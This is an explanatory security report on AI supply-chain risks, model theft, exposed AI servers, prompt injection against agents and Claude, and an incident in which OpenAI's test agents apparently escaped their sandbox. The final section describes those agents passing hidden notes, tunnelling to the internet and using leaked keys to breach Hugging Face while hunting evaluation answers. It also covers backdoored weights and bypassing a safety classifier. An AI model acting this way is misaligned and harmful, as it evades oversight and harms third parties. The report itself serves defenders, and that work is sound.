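| PickleBall | Permits the functions each library needs | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The researchers assembled the test set and made some of the malicious models, so the percentages may not hold for other files. ModelScan missed five malicious models because they used harmful functions that were not on its list, and three more because they fetched their harmful part from elsewhere during loading. ModelTracer missed some malicious models because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. An attacker can test a file against a public scanner before uploading it, and the researchers built two models that got past both scanners.

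False alarms are a problem too. If 10 of 10,000 models were malicious, then at the rates in the table ModelScan would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 630 safe ones, so only about 1 warning in 70 would be real. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a popular language-tagging model that Kellas's team then reviewed by hand and found harmless, but few engineers would do that review for every warning.

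A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular key approved these exact files. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool lists a hash for every file in the model and signs the list, so the check fails if a file is changed or added. Signing is voluntary, and many models are unsigned. If the developer of an unsigned model publishes hashes somewhere other than the download page, engineers can compare the files with those.

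Engineers should first load the model on an isolated machine with no keys, customer data or internet access, so that harmful code has nothing worth stealing and no way to send data out. They can also log which files and network addresses the loading program tries to reach, although this test will miss code that is set to run a week later.

Finally, the company should pin the version by recording the hash of the files it checked, keeping its own copy and making every deployment load that copy. A script that downloads the latest version each time would load new uploads unchecked.

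A model can pass all of these checks and still behave badly because of how it may have been trained. Besides the data-stealing backdoor described in the previous section, the assistant's base model could have learned to approve any refund when a complaint contains a certain phrase. A file scanner would miss this because it looks for instructions, and the behaviour is stored only in the model's weights. Testing is also unlikely to find it, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. The company can reduce the risk by choosing a developer it has reason to trust, and limit the damage by requiring a clerk to approve large refunds.

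### Keeping the weights from being copied

Only the hosting service, and occasionally an engineer who needs to, should be able to read the company's fine-tuned weights. But training jobs save partially trained versions as they run, and copies end up in backups, container images, test machines and laptops. Each of these needs the same access restrictions as the original and an entry in the inventory.

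How quickly a thief can copy a model's weights depends on how much data can leave the network. A model with 14 billion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up 28 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under four minutes. If the assistant sends 5,000 answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, it needs only 10 megabytes a day. With a limit of 20 megabytes a day, copying the weights would take 1,400 days, or 350 if the thief first compressed each parameter to half a byte.

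Such a limit protects some models much better than others. Many companies fine-tune by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leaving the base model unchanged. A thief who can download the base model needs to steal only the adapter, and could transfer a 100-megabyte adapter out in five days.

The developers of the most capable models have much more to lose if their weights are stolen. Training one of these models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief gets the model without doing the research. Many of the safeguards against misuse are also in the weights, so a thief could try to remove them with further training.

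The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for these developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
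| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

*Verifying LLM Inference* focuses on moving from level 3 to level 4. It proposes checking a model's output for signs that someone is smuggling out weights inside it, to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Some developers tie the levels to what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets level 2 for a model that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The framework recommends level 4 for a model that automates AI research, but only if the whole field adopts that level together, which gives the developer a reason to wait for its competitors.

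*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for RAND's top security level. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives, and two people must authorise critical operations.

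The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. The limit on outgoing data may rule out training one model across several sites. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not try to protect them against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Even if developers solve these problems, the design suits models they use internally rather than public chatbots, which have to be connected to their users.

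The appliance company's base model is public, so it does not need an enclave. A private bucket, a short list of readers and an alert for unusually large downloads would be proportionate.

### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

The software around a model can be an easier target than the model file. LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects applications to models from many companies, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several services. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into the package, and a theft from the training-data company Mercor followed.

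The attack began with Trivy, a widely used open-source security scanner. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* traces it to late February, when an autonomous AI bot exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository and stole a privileged token. On March 19, a hacking group called TeamPCP used leftover access to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

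LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived keys for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read the key for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine.

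Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital, the technology arm of England's health service, puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. The safer course is to check anything installed before 16:00, as LiteLLM advises.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that the attackers tested stolen keys with TruffleHog, a scanner that defenders also use, and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours.

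Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and, at the time, Meta. It publicly confirmed the breach on March 31. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, confirmed that the malware let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to 30 and that the intruder downloaded personal data. Hartman adds that the intruder reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

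Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed a much larger theft of about 4 terabytes. According to Hartman, this supposedly included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the group published samples, including apparent Slack messages and two videos. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but cannot show how much. Teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the data, and that Mercor had not confirmed a link to the group's claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) nevertheless reported the 4 terabytes as Mercor's own finding.

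When Mercor (2026) finished its investigation in June, it said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that the impact on customers' information was very limited. It didn't say how many experts were affected, but one percent would be nearly 50,000 people. A lawsuit filed in April alleged that more than 40,000 people were exposed.

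Meta paused its work with Mercor within days because the breach might have revealed how Meta trains its models. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had since increased their work with it, which seems to conflict with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Bindley (2026), writing in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits by April. Mercor denies the allegations. Despite the breach, Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion by July, twice its previous one, according to Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

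### Which checks would have helped

If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a version from before the attack, its build system would not have run the malicious scanner. LiteLLM's users were also safe if they had pinned an earlier version, as the project's official container image did. A pin should include the file's hash as well as the version number, because someone with a stolen publishing key might add a new file to an old release. PyPI has since reduced this risk by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

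Pinned software still needs updates, and an engineer who upgraded on the morning of March 24 would have pinned the malicious version. Willison recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have been enough here because PyPI removed both versions the same day. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem during the wait. It also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

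LiteLLM is replacing its permanent publishing keys with credentials that expire quickly. A key that lasted only minutes would probably have expired before the attackers were ready to upload. But a malicious scanner running alongside the publishing step could use even a short-lived key immediately, so LiteLLM is also separating scanning from publishing. The project now signs its container images so that users can detect a release published with a stolen password.

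An inventory would have shortened the response to the attack, though it would not have prevented it. The appliance company could search its bills of materials for LiteLLM, which agent frameworks and MCP servers often install without the user asking for it. It could also ask each supplier that day whether its products included LiteLLM. The attackers started using keys within 24 hours, so a company that took a week to find its affected machines would have replaced the keys too late.

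Several common checks would have found nothing. A list of known flaws does not yet include a malicious release published an hour earlier. Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would not have helped, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and never changed the repository. Mercor's storage could have passed every test for public access and still been open to an intruder with a working credential.

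Mercor's customers could not have pinned its software or replaced its keys, but they could decide how much data it held. Mercor says the impact on customers was limited partly because many of them have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. The appliance company could likewise have its contractors label tickets inside the company's systems, without giving them a copy.

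## Finding misconfigured AI applications and servers

Many AI servers are open to anyone who finds their address. Attackers don't need to steal a key first, as they did with LiteLLM's publishing key before poisoning it. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that the firm Legit Security found hundreds of model servers and vector databases leaking emails, financial records and API keys.

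The appliance company can look for such servers from outside its network and from inside, by reading its own settings. It needs to do both because the results can differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16503* (2026), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of known flaws, describes a one-click template from VPS.org for installing the database service Supabase. The template made the database reachable from any internet address with the password "postgres". Docker, which the template used, adds its own network rules, so a standard firewall on the machine did not block outsiders. An engineer who read only the firewall's settings would have missed the exposure, which an attempt to connect from outside would have revealed.

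External tests also miss some misconfigurations. A notebook reachable only from the office network looks closed from the internet, even if every employee can run code in it. A server that correctly rejects unauthenticated requests may still keep no logs, or run under a service identity that can read every storage bucket in the account.

### Testing from outside

The team first needs a list of addresses to test. When a website gets a certificate for encrypted connections, the issuer normally publishes the site's host name in a public record called a Certificate Transparency log. Searching these logs for the company's domain might turn up an "ai-demo" address created for a sales meeting. The logs will not list servers without certificates, and a wildcard certificate covers the names under a domain without listing them.

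Internet scan databases such as Shodan and Censys fill part of that gap. Their operators connect to addresses across the internet and record which programs respond. The team can search these databases for its own addresses, including those it currently rents through its cloud accounts. The records may be days old, and a rented address may have belonged to somebody else during the scan, so the team still has to test each result itself.

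The team can test for open access by sending a harmless request without credentials, such as one for the server's version or list of models. The request should come from a home or mobile connection, since the server may allow open access from the office's address. A refusal suggests that access is restricted. A login page is weaker evidence, because the page may require a password while the API behind it does not. A timeout is inconclusive, so the request should be repeated. On a workflow builder, the tester should stop once the page opens, because running a workflow could send a real email or issue a refund.

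### Reading the settings from inside

For each server in the inventory, the team reads the network rules to see who can connect. It looks for any rule that admits 0.0.0.0/0, which means every address on the internet. The team then checks that both the web page and the programming interface require authentication, and that no default passwords remain.

The team also checks what the server's service identity can reach, since that determines how much an intruder could do after getting in. Encryption matters less here than in compliance checklists, because an open database decrypts its records for anyone who queries it. It still protects data from someone who intercepts a connection or steals a disk.

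The team should also confirm that logging is on, that the server cannot delete its own logs, and that the logs omit passwords and keys.

### What the surveys counted

The security firm Intruder ran one of the largest outside tests in 2026, which Marr describes in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. Intruder searched certificate logs for host names beginning with "ai" or "llm", along with names associated with popular AI tools, and found just over 2 million hosts running about 1 million reachable services. It then checked which of the AI programs among them required a login.

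| Program | What it does | Reachable | No login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs downloaded models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Builds AI workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page for models | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Intruder sent "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% responded. These servers had all listed their models without requiring a login, so some of the other 69% may have failed to respond for a reason other than access control, such as a model too large for the machine. The true share of open servers may therefore be higher.

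Sampling by host name makes the result hard to apply to other servers. It favours machines with a domain name and a certificate, whose owners took at least some care in setting them up. It misses test servers that engineers reach by IP address and servers with uninformative names. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack used Shodan to search for the program instead of the name and counted about 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, apparently in the EU alone. That is almost five times Intruder's total for the whole internet. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reports a separate finding that 56% of exposed AI systems were on home connections, which rarely have a host name beginning with "ai". Intruder's 31% is good evidence that open Ollama servers are common, but it is not the rate for all Ollama servers.

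Marr also claims that the problem is growing, because Cisco's researchers found only 18% of servers open in September 2025. But according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025), Cisco's total of about 1,100 servers included many with no model loaded, while Intruder queried only servers that listed one. This difference could by itself explain the rise from 18% to 31%.

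*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a later count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before the server returns anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many applications instead return an ordinary page with a login form. Intruder's count is smaller but is better evidence about access, because the firm tested whether the Ollama servers would carry out requests from unauthenticated users.

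### Checks for each kind of system

The appliance company needs a different test for each kind of system, because a login that protects one may not exist on another.

| System | Check | Sign of failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Ask for its models and send "Hello" without a login | It answers, or its logs contain prompts from unknown addresses | Admit only the application that uses it, and put a login in front |
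| Workflow builder | Open its address in a private browser window | Workflows appear, or somebody has edited one without explanation | Turn off automatic login, restrict the network and replace stored keys |
| AI gateway | Call a model with no key, then with the example key from the setup guide | Either call works, or spending rises unexpectedly | Set a new master key and give each application its own key and spending limit |
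| Notebook or experiment tracker | Open its address from a home connection | Files or training runs appear | Require a login, use a private network and reduce its permissions |
| Managed AI service | List every identity that can call models or change agents | Nobody can explain an entry, or calls come from an unused region | Limit each application to the models and data it needs |
| AI-built application | Try to read each database table while signed out, then as another customer | Other people's records appear | Write access rules for every table and test them again |

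Ollama has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which is safe enough for an engineer working alone. It becomes exposed when somebody changes the setting to accept connections from anywhere so that a colleague can use the model. insecurestack puts the immediate responsibility on cloud providers, which advertise one-click setups for running models without explaining the risk well. Providers could fix this by closing those setups to outside connections by default, but until they do, customers have to check whether their own are open.

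An open model server may expose its owner's paid accounts and users' conversations, as well as its computing power. Marr found 518 models on these servers that passed requests on to well-known commercial models, so a stranger could use a paid service on the owner's account. Ollama does not store conversations itself, but a chat page connected to it often does. Intruder found one open page that displayed a user's conversation history about what looked like company software.

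### Tools that hold many keys

A workflow builder lets people connect models, databases and other services by drawing a diagram. It stores a key for each service so that workflows can run unattended. Intruder found an open Flowise page at one company that exposed the complete design of a chatbot business, including the instructions for each client's bot. Flowise hid the values of the stored keys, but a visitor who could edit a workflow could still make it use those keys to fetch data and send the results elsewhere.

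AI gateways such as LiteLLM, which pass an application's requests to models from many companies, also keep many keys in one place. They usually have a master key that can create other keys. If an administrator copies the example master key from the setup guide, anyone who has read the guide knows it. Intruder found similar fixed passwords in the setup files of several AI projects.

Langflow shows how a default setting can make a software flaw easier to exploit. Automatic login, which signs visitors in as the administrator without asking for a password, was on by default when the flaws were disclosed in October 2026. With this setting on, anyone who can reach the page can exploit a flaw that should be open only to signed-in users. An intruder with administrator access may not need a flaw, since Langflow lets users add their own Python code to a workflow.

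A company that found such a server would have to both install the update and turn off automatic login, because the update does not add a password, and without the update attackers could still exploit flaws that don't require one. The company should also set its own administrator password, restrict who can connect, and replace every key the server held. Finally, it should open the page in a private browser window to confirm that a login is required. Only about 8% of the Langflow servers in Intruder's survey had no login, so most owners had probably turned off automatic login or put another login in front of the server.

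Version checks belong in the same test. For one AI tool that Marr does not name, more than 90% of the sampled servers had serious known flaws. A week later, after another flaw that let attackers run code was published, none was fully patched. A team that checks versions only once a quarter would miss changes this quick.

### Notebooks and managed services

Jupyter, the most common notebook program, requires a token by default, but people often turn this off on machines they believe are private because it is a nuisance. Experiment trackers need a separate test, since some have no authentication until an administrator sets it up.

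On managed services, the cloud provider handles the login, so the usual fault is a permission that is too broad. One example is the overly powerful default identity that Tenable found on many organisations' Google notebooks. At the appliance company, an engineer might have given the website's back end permission to perform every action on the model service because a narrower permission had failed. The website would work normally, but someone who stole its credentials could read the fine-tuning jobs, change the agent's instructions or call the most expensive models.

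Requests from outside will not reveal excess permissions. The team has to compare the permissions each identity holds with those it has used in the past few months, and remove the unused ones, except any that a yearly job needs. It should test the website after each change. The team should also check its logging settings. Amazon Bedrock, for example, does not record the text of prompts and answers unless the customer turns that on.

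### Applications that AI built

Employees with no programming training can now describe an application to an AI tool and publish it the same day. Suppose the appliance company's warehouse manager uses one of these tools, Lovable, to build a page for tracking returns, and the page stores customers' names and addresses in a Supabase database. The manager may never have seen the database or known that it needed access rules. AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

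In an ordinary web application, a program on the company's server decides which records to send. Many Supabase applications instead let the visitor's browser query the database directly, using a key that is public by design and that anyone can read in the page's code. *Aikido*, a partner page on Supabase's site, explains that protection depends on row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. Without these rules, the page still works, but a stranger with the key may be able to download every customer's address.

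Several outlets reported in September 2026 that more than 16,000 such databases were open. The figure comes from UpGuard, the firm that found Veritone's open servers. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* identifies the original report as *Everything Everywhere*, which UpGuard published on September 23. Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) describes the method. UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase, took the public key from each site's code and tried to read a table called "users". If that table didn't exist, the database sometimes suggested the name of another table.

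UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 databases, about 5% of the domains. The real share is probably higher, because the test would have missed a readable database that had no "users" table and returned no helpful error message. Some readable tables may be public on purpose, though. UpGuard mostly judged the contents from the names of tables and columns, which suggested personal data in 9,104 of the databases. Of the few it examined more closely, one belonged to a service for people moving to Canada and held nearly 5,000 customer records, including 884 passwords in plain text. Another held personal details of 25,000 people connected with an African country's consular service.

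The total also includes applications that people wrote themselves. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames applications built by AI coding agents, but a count of open databases cannot show how much of the problem AI caused. Measuring that would require comparing these applications with similar ones that people programmed by hand.

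Studies limited to AI-built applications have produced very different figures, mainly because they count different things. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found tables that anyone could read on 39 sites, or 3.6%. The 98% in the title includes minor faults. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a study in which the German firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those sent email addresses. Some of the records may have been meant to be public, such as a shop's products, and some of the addresses were public contacts or test data. Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, warned against treating its figures as a leak rate.

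Two news articles give different figures for the same study by the security firm Red Access. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 public assets from four AI building and hosting services, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which follows an article in WIRED, says 5,000 applications had almost no security and close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. The second account is more specific, so the smaller number is safer to quote.

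Lovable and its critics disagree about who should prevent these faults. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) records a critical flaw in the access rules of sites that Lovable generated up to April 2025. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The contract may say so, but the warehouse manager has no reason to know there is a setting to check, and a safe default would protect him anyway.

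Supabase has moved in that direction by turning on row-level security by default for tables created through its control panel. It also stopped making new tables automatically accessible through its data interface, starting with new projects in May 2026 and extending the change to existing projects on October 30. Tables that already existed keep their old permissions. The appliance company must therefore check every older table, as well as any that an AI agent created outside the control panel.

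The team can find these applications by searching the web for the company's name together with the addresses that AI builders give their customers' sites. Axios reports that search engines had indexed many of the applications and that some of the builders made them public by default. In each application, the tester creates two ordinary accounts, adds an invented return to each, and uses the first account to request the second's record. The tester then repeats the request without signing in. Neither request should retrieve anything.

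Row-level security also leaves a gap that this test can miss. Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) explains that the rules control access to rows, not columns. If everyone can read a row to see a user's name and picture, they can also request the email address in that row. Moving private columns to a separate table fixes this.

Testing from outside whether strangers can change data is harder, because a successful test alters real data. Without access to the account, RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe* can demonstrate only two of the product's nine checks, and neither covers whether the rules restrict writing. The team should read those rules directly or test a copy of the database. Write access caused much of the danger at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder wrote none of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports Wiz's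 finding that the site's open Supabase database held 1.5 million access tokens and let anyone impersonate any agent or alter public posts.

### DeepSeek's logs and 302.ai's files

Professional AI companies have made equally basic mistakes. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the app store charts, Wiz found one of the company's databases open to the internet with no password. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The ClickHouse database held chat histories, secret keys and operational logs. Visitors had full control of it, so an intruder could have copied, changed or deleted records. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch.

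An outside test would have caught this fault, as at Veritone. An inside check could have found two mistakes: a network rule that allowed traffic from the internet and a database with no password. Correcting either would have kept casual visitors out. Removing keys from the logs before the logs were stored would have limited the damage even if both mistakes remained. The keys still needed replacing afterwards, because someone else could have found the database as quickly as Wiz did.

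In October 2026, a similar exposure came to light at 302.ai, an aggregator that offers many companies' models through one service. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files included private AI chats and business documents. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher number and calls the source an open database, although it was a storage bucket. The distinction affects the fix, because a bucket needs its public access turned off and any sharing links cancelled, while a database needs a login and a network rule.

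The number of files isn't a measure of how many people the exposure affected, since one customer may have uploaded thousands. A business that used the service would first need to find out which documents its staff had sent. An aggregator may also keep copies, which a contract with the model's maker would not cover. The appliance company can test any AI service it uses by having an employee upload a harmless file, copy its web address and open it in a private browser window. If the file appears, the address alone is enough to read it. If it doesn't, the supplier's bucket may still be open in some other way, so the company has to ask the supplier how it checks.

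### What attackers look for and how soon

Attackers can use the same scan databases as defenders. Tailscale reports that Cisco's team found 1,100 Ollama servers, most of them within ten minutes. MEXC's article describes a criminal operation that the security firm Pillar Security named Bizarre Bazaar. Its members look for AI servers on port 11434, Ollama's default port, and check whether the servers require a password. They then sell access to the stolen computing power.

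This would probably appear in an open server's logs as a request for the list of models, a short test prompt and then long periods of heavy use. The first two steps alone do not prove an attack, because Intruder's harmless "Hello" would look the same. Prompts sent outside the company's working hours, or on subjects unrelated to kitchen appliances, are stronger evidence. Moving Ollama to another port will not hide it for long, since scan databases can recognise the program by its replies.

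A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users, so every request it receives comes from somebody scanning or attacking. The appliance company could set up a decoy that imitates Ollama, returns a list of invented models and records each request. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that outsiders can list the tools of an MCP server that lacks authentication, so the company could add a decoy MCP server as well as a false gateway login. The honeypot must have no connection to the company's network and hold no working credentials. It can hold a fake key that triggers an alert when somebody tries it, which would distinguish visitors who steal credentials from those who only count servers.

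The time between switching on the decoy and receiving the first request shows roughly how long a real mistake at a similar address would go unnoticed by strangers. They may find any single decoy unusually early or late, so the company should run several in the same cloud regions as its real servers. If strangers typically arrive within hours, a weekly outside scan is too slow. The team should run the test automatically after every deployment and every change to the network rules. If a server fails, the team should treat any keys on it as stolen.

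## Working out what an AI agent can reach and be made to do

A server that requires a login will still accept requests from the company's own agent, so anyone who can influence the agent may get past the login without knowing a password. To judge that risk, the appliance company has to work out which accounts each agent can use, whose text it reads and where it can send data.

### How an outsider borrows an agent's access

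An agent may act on the contents of a customer's complaint, whereas conventional helpdesk software only stores it. Suppose the appliance company gives its support clerks an assistant, separate from the one on the website, that reads incoming emails, looks up orders and old tickets, and sends replies.

A fraudster emails a complaint about a toaster and includes a sentence telling the company's AI assistant to send the last 50 customers' addresses to an outside mailbox. The assistant has to read the email to do its job, and its model treats that sentence as an instruction. The model calls the orders tool, and the orders server returns the addresses because the assistant's token is valid. The model then calls the email tool, which also accepts the assistant's token and sends the addresses. Both token checks work as designed, and the fraudster doesn't need an account.

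The assistant has become a confused deputy. The servers receive only the assistant's identity, so they cannot determine whose request it is carrying out. The logs do not show this either. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because they record every change under the agent's own identity.

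An insider can also use an agent's permissions without hiding any text. In another of the agency's examples, someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its file permissions allow it and the system doesn't check whether the person asking is entitled to have them deleted.

### Listing accounts, inputs and ways out

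The team starts with the agent's identities and tokens. The inventory lists one service identity for the clerks' assistant, but an agent usually has access to more. It may have a token for each MCP server, keys in a configuration file and OAuth permissions from clerks who connected their mailboxes. The rented machine it runs on often has a cloud identity too. If the agent can run code or open files, the team should count every key on that machine as one the agent can use.

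Next, the team works out what each identity permits in practice, which a tool's name may not show. For example, if "look up order" accepts any database query and the orders server's login can read every table, the agent can read every table too. The team can check by calling each tool with the agent's token on a test copy and making requests the tool should refuse, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The team also has to trace the connections of each server the agent can reach, since a server with internet access may pass on requests from an agent that has none.

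Then the team lists the text that outsiders can write and the agent will read. Emails and web pages are obvious examples, but a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout also reaches the model when it looks up the order. The list also includes the tool descriptions that outside MCP servers supply.

The next step is to identify the sensitive sources the agent can read and the channels through which data can leave. These channels include sending an email and opening a web address, since the address can contain data that the website's owner will see in the logs. Willison (2026) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

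### Counting the routes

For the clerks' assistant, the lists might look like this:

| Text outsiders can write | Sensitive sources | Outward channels |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails | Order database | Sending email |
| Email attachments | Ticket bucket | Images that the clerk's browser loads from other websites |
| Delivery notes | Retrieval store | |
| | Staff address book | |

Hostile text can arrive in three ways, reach four sources and use two channels, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes. Blocking images from other websites leaves 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 and barely affects the clerks' work. Also removing the email tool leaves no routes, but clerks then have to send every reply themselves. Removing the ticket bucket, one of the four sources, would only reduce the 24 routes to 18. Channels are the best place to cut here because there are the fewest of them.

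The public assistant on the website will always have a way to send data out, because its answers go to whoever is typing. The company therefore has to restrict the assistant's sources, so that the orders server returns only the current customer's orders.

The count treats all routes as equal, although losing the order database would be much worse than losing the staff address book. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve moving data, such as a fraudulent refund, which requires only hostile text and a refund tool. A clerk who sends the assistant's drafts without reading them reopens the email channel that the company thought it had closed. If one agent saves a complaint containing hostile text in the retrieval store on Monday, another agent with different tools may read it on Friday, so the team should count agents that share a store as one system.

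### Attacks on Claude's defences

The count also depends on finding every channel, which is difficult even for AI companies. Anthropic's chatbot Claude keeps memories of earlier conversations and can open web pages. According to Willison, its fetch tool opens only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. If a hostile page contains instructions to add the user's secrets to the end of an address, the tool should refuse the resulting address because it is new. The rule barely restricts users, since they can still open any page that a search finds. But Ayush Paul found a hole in the design and got Claude to leak private information.

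Lists of approved destinations can fail too. Claude's code execution environment restricted outgoing connections but allowed them to Anthropic's API. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* explains that a hidden prompt could make Claude search the user's past conversations and upload the results through that API to the attacker's account. The team therefore needs to check whose account receives the data as well as which site.

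Programming agents carry more risk because they can run commands on a developer's machine. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how Johann Rehberger took control of Anthropic's programming agent by asking it to summarise a web page. The agent was in an automatic mode that relies on a classifier, a model that labels actions as safe or unsafe. By Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic responded that this mode is a convenience and not a security guarantee. He argues that an attacker can get past the classifier with a series of harmless-looking steps, and recommends isolating the agent and limiting its outgoing connections.

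These demonstrations show that each attack can work, but not how often it works or whether other companies' models resist it better. A low success rate can also mislead buyers, because attackers can retry. If a hostile email has a 1 in 200 chance of misleading a model, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Stolen keys in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

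In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents used an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection.

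The sandbox could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for it. From May, agents used that credential to leave notes for one another on the server, without needing to exploit any flaw. They also found flaws that let them use the server as a confused deputy, making it fetch material from the internet, which they could not access themselves.

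After the agents' activity knocked the server offline in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. Within two days, agents were reaching the internet through the server again. They also started a new message board by writing notes in folder names.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face keys in a public dataset, the kind of leak that Truffle Security's scan counted. All 14 still worked and gave write access. The agent shared them, and over the next three days agents used leaked keys together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging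 Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken over roughly two and a half days, about five a minute.

The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that these tasks were a significant reason the agents began probing the sandbox.

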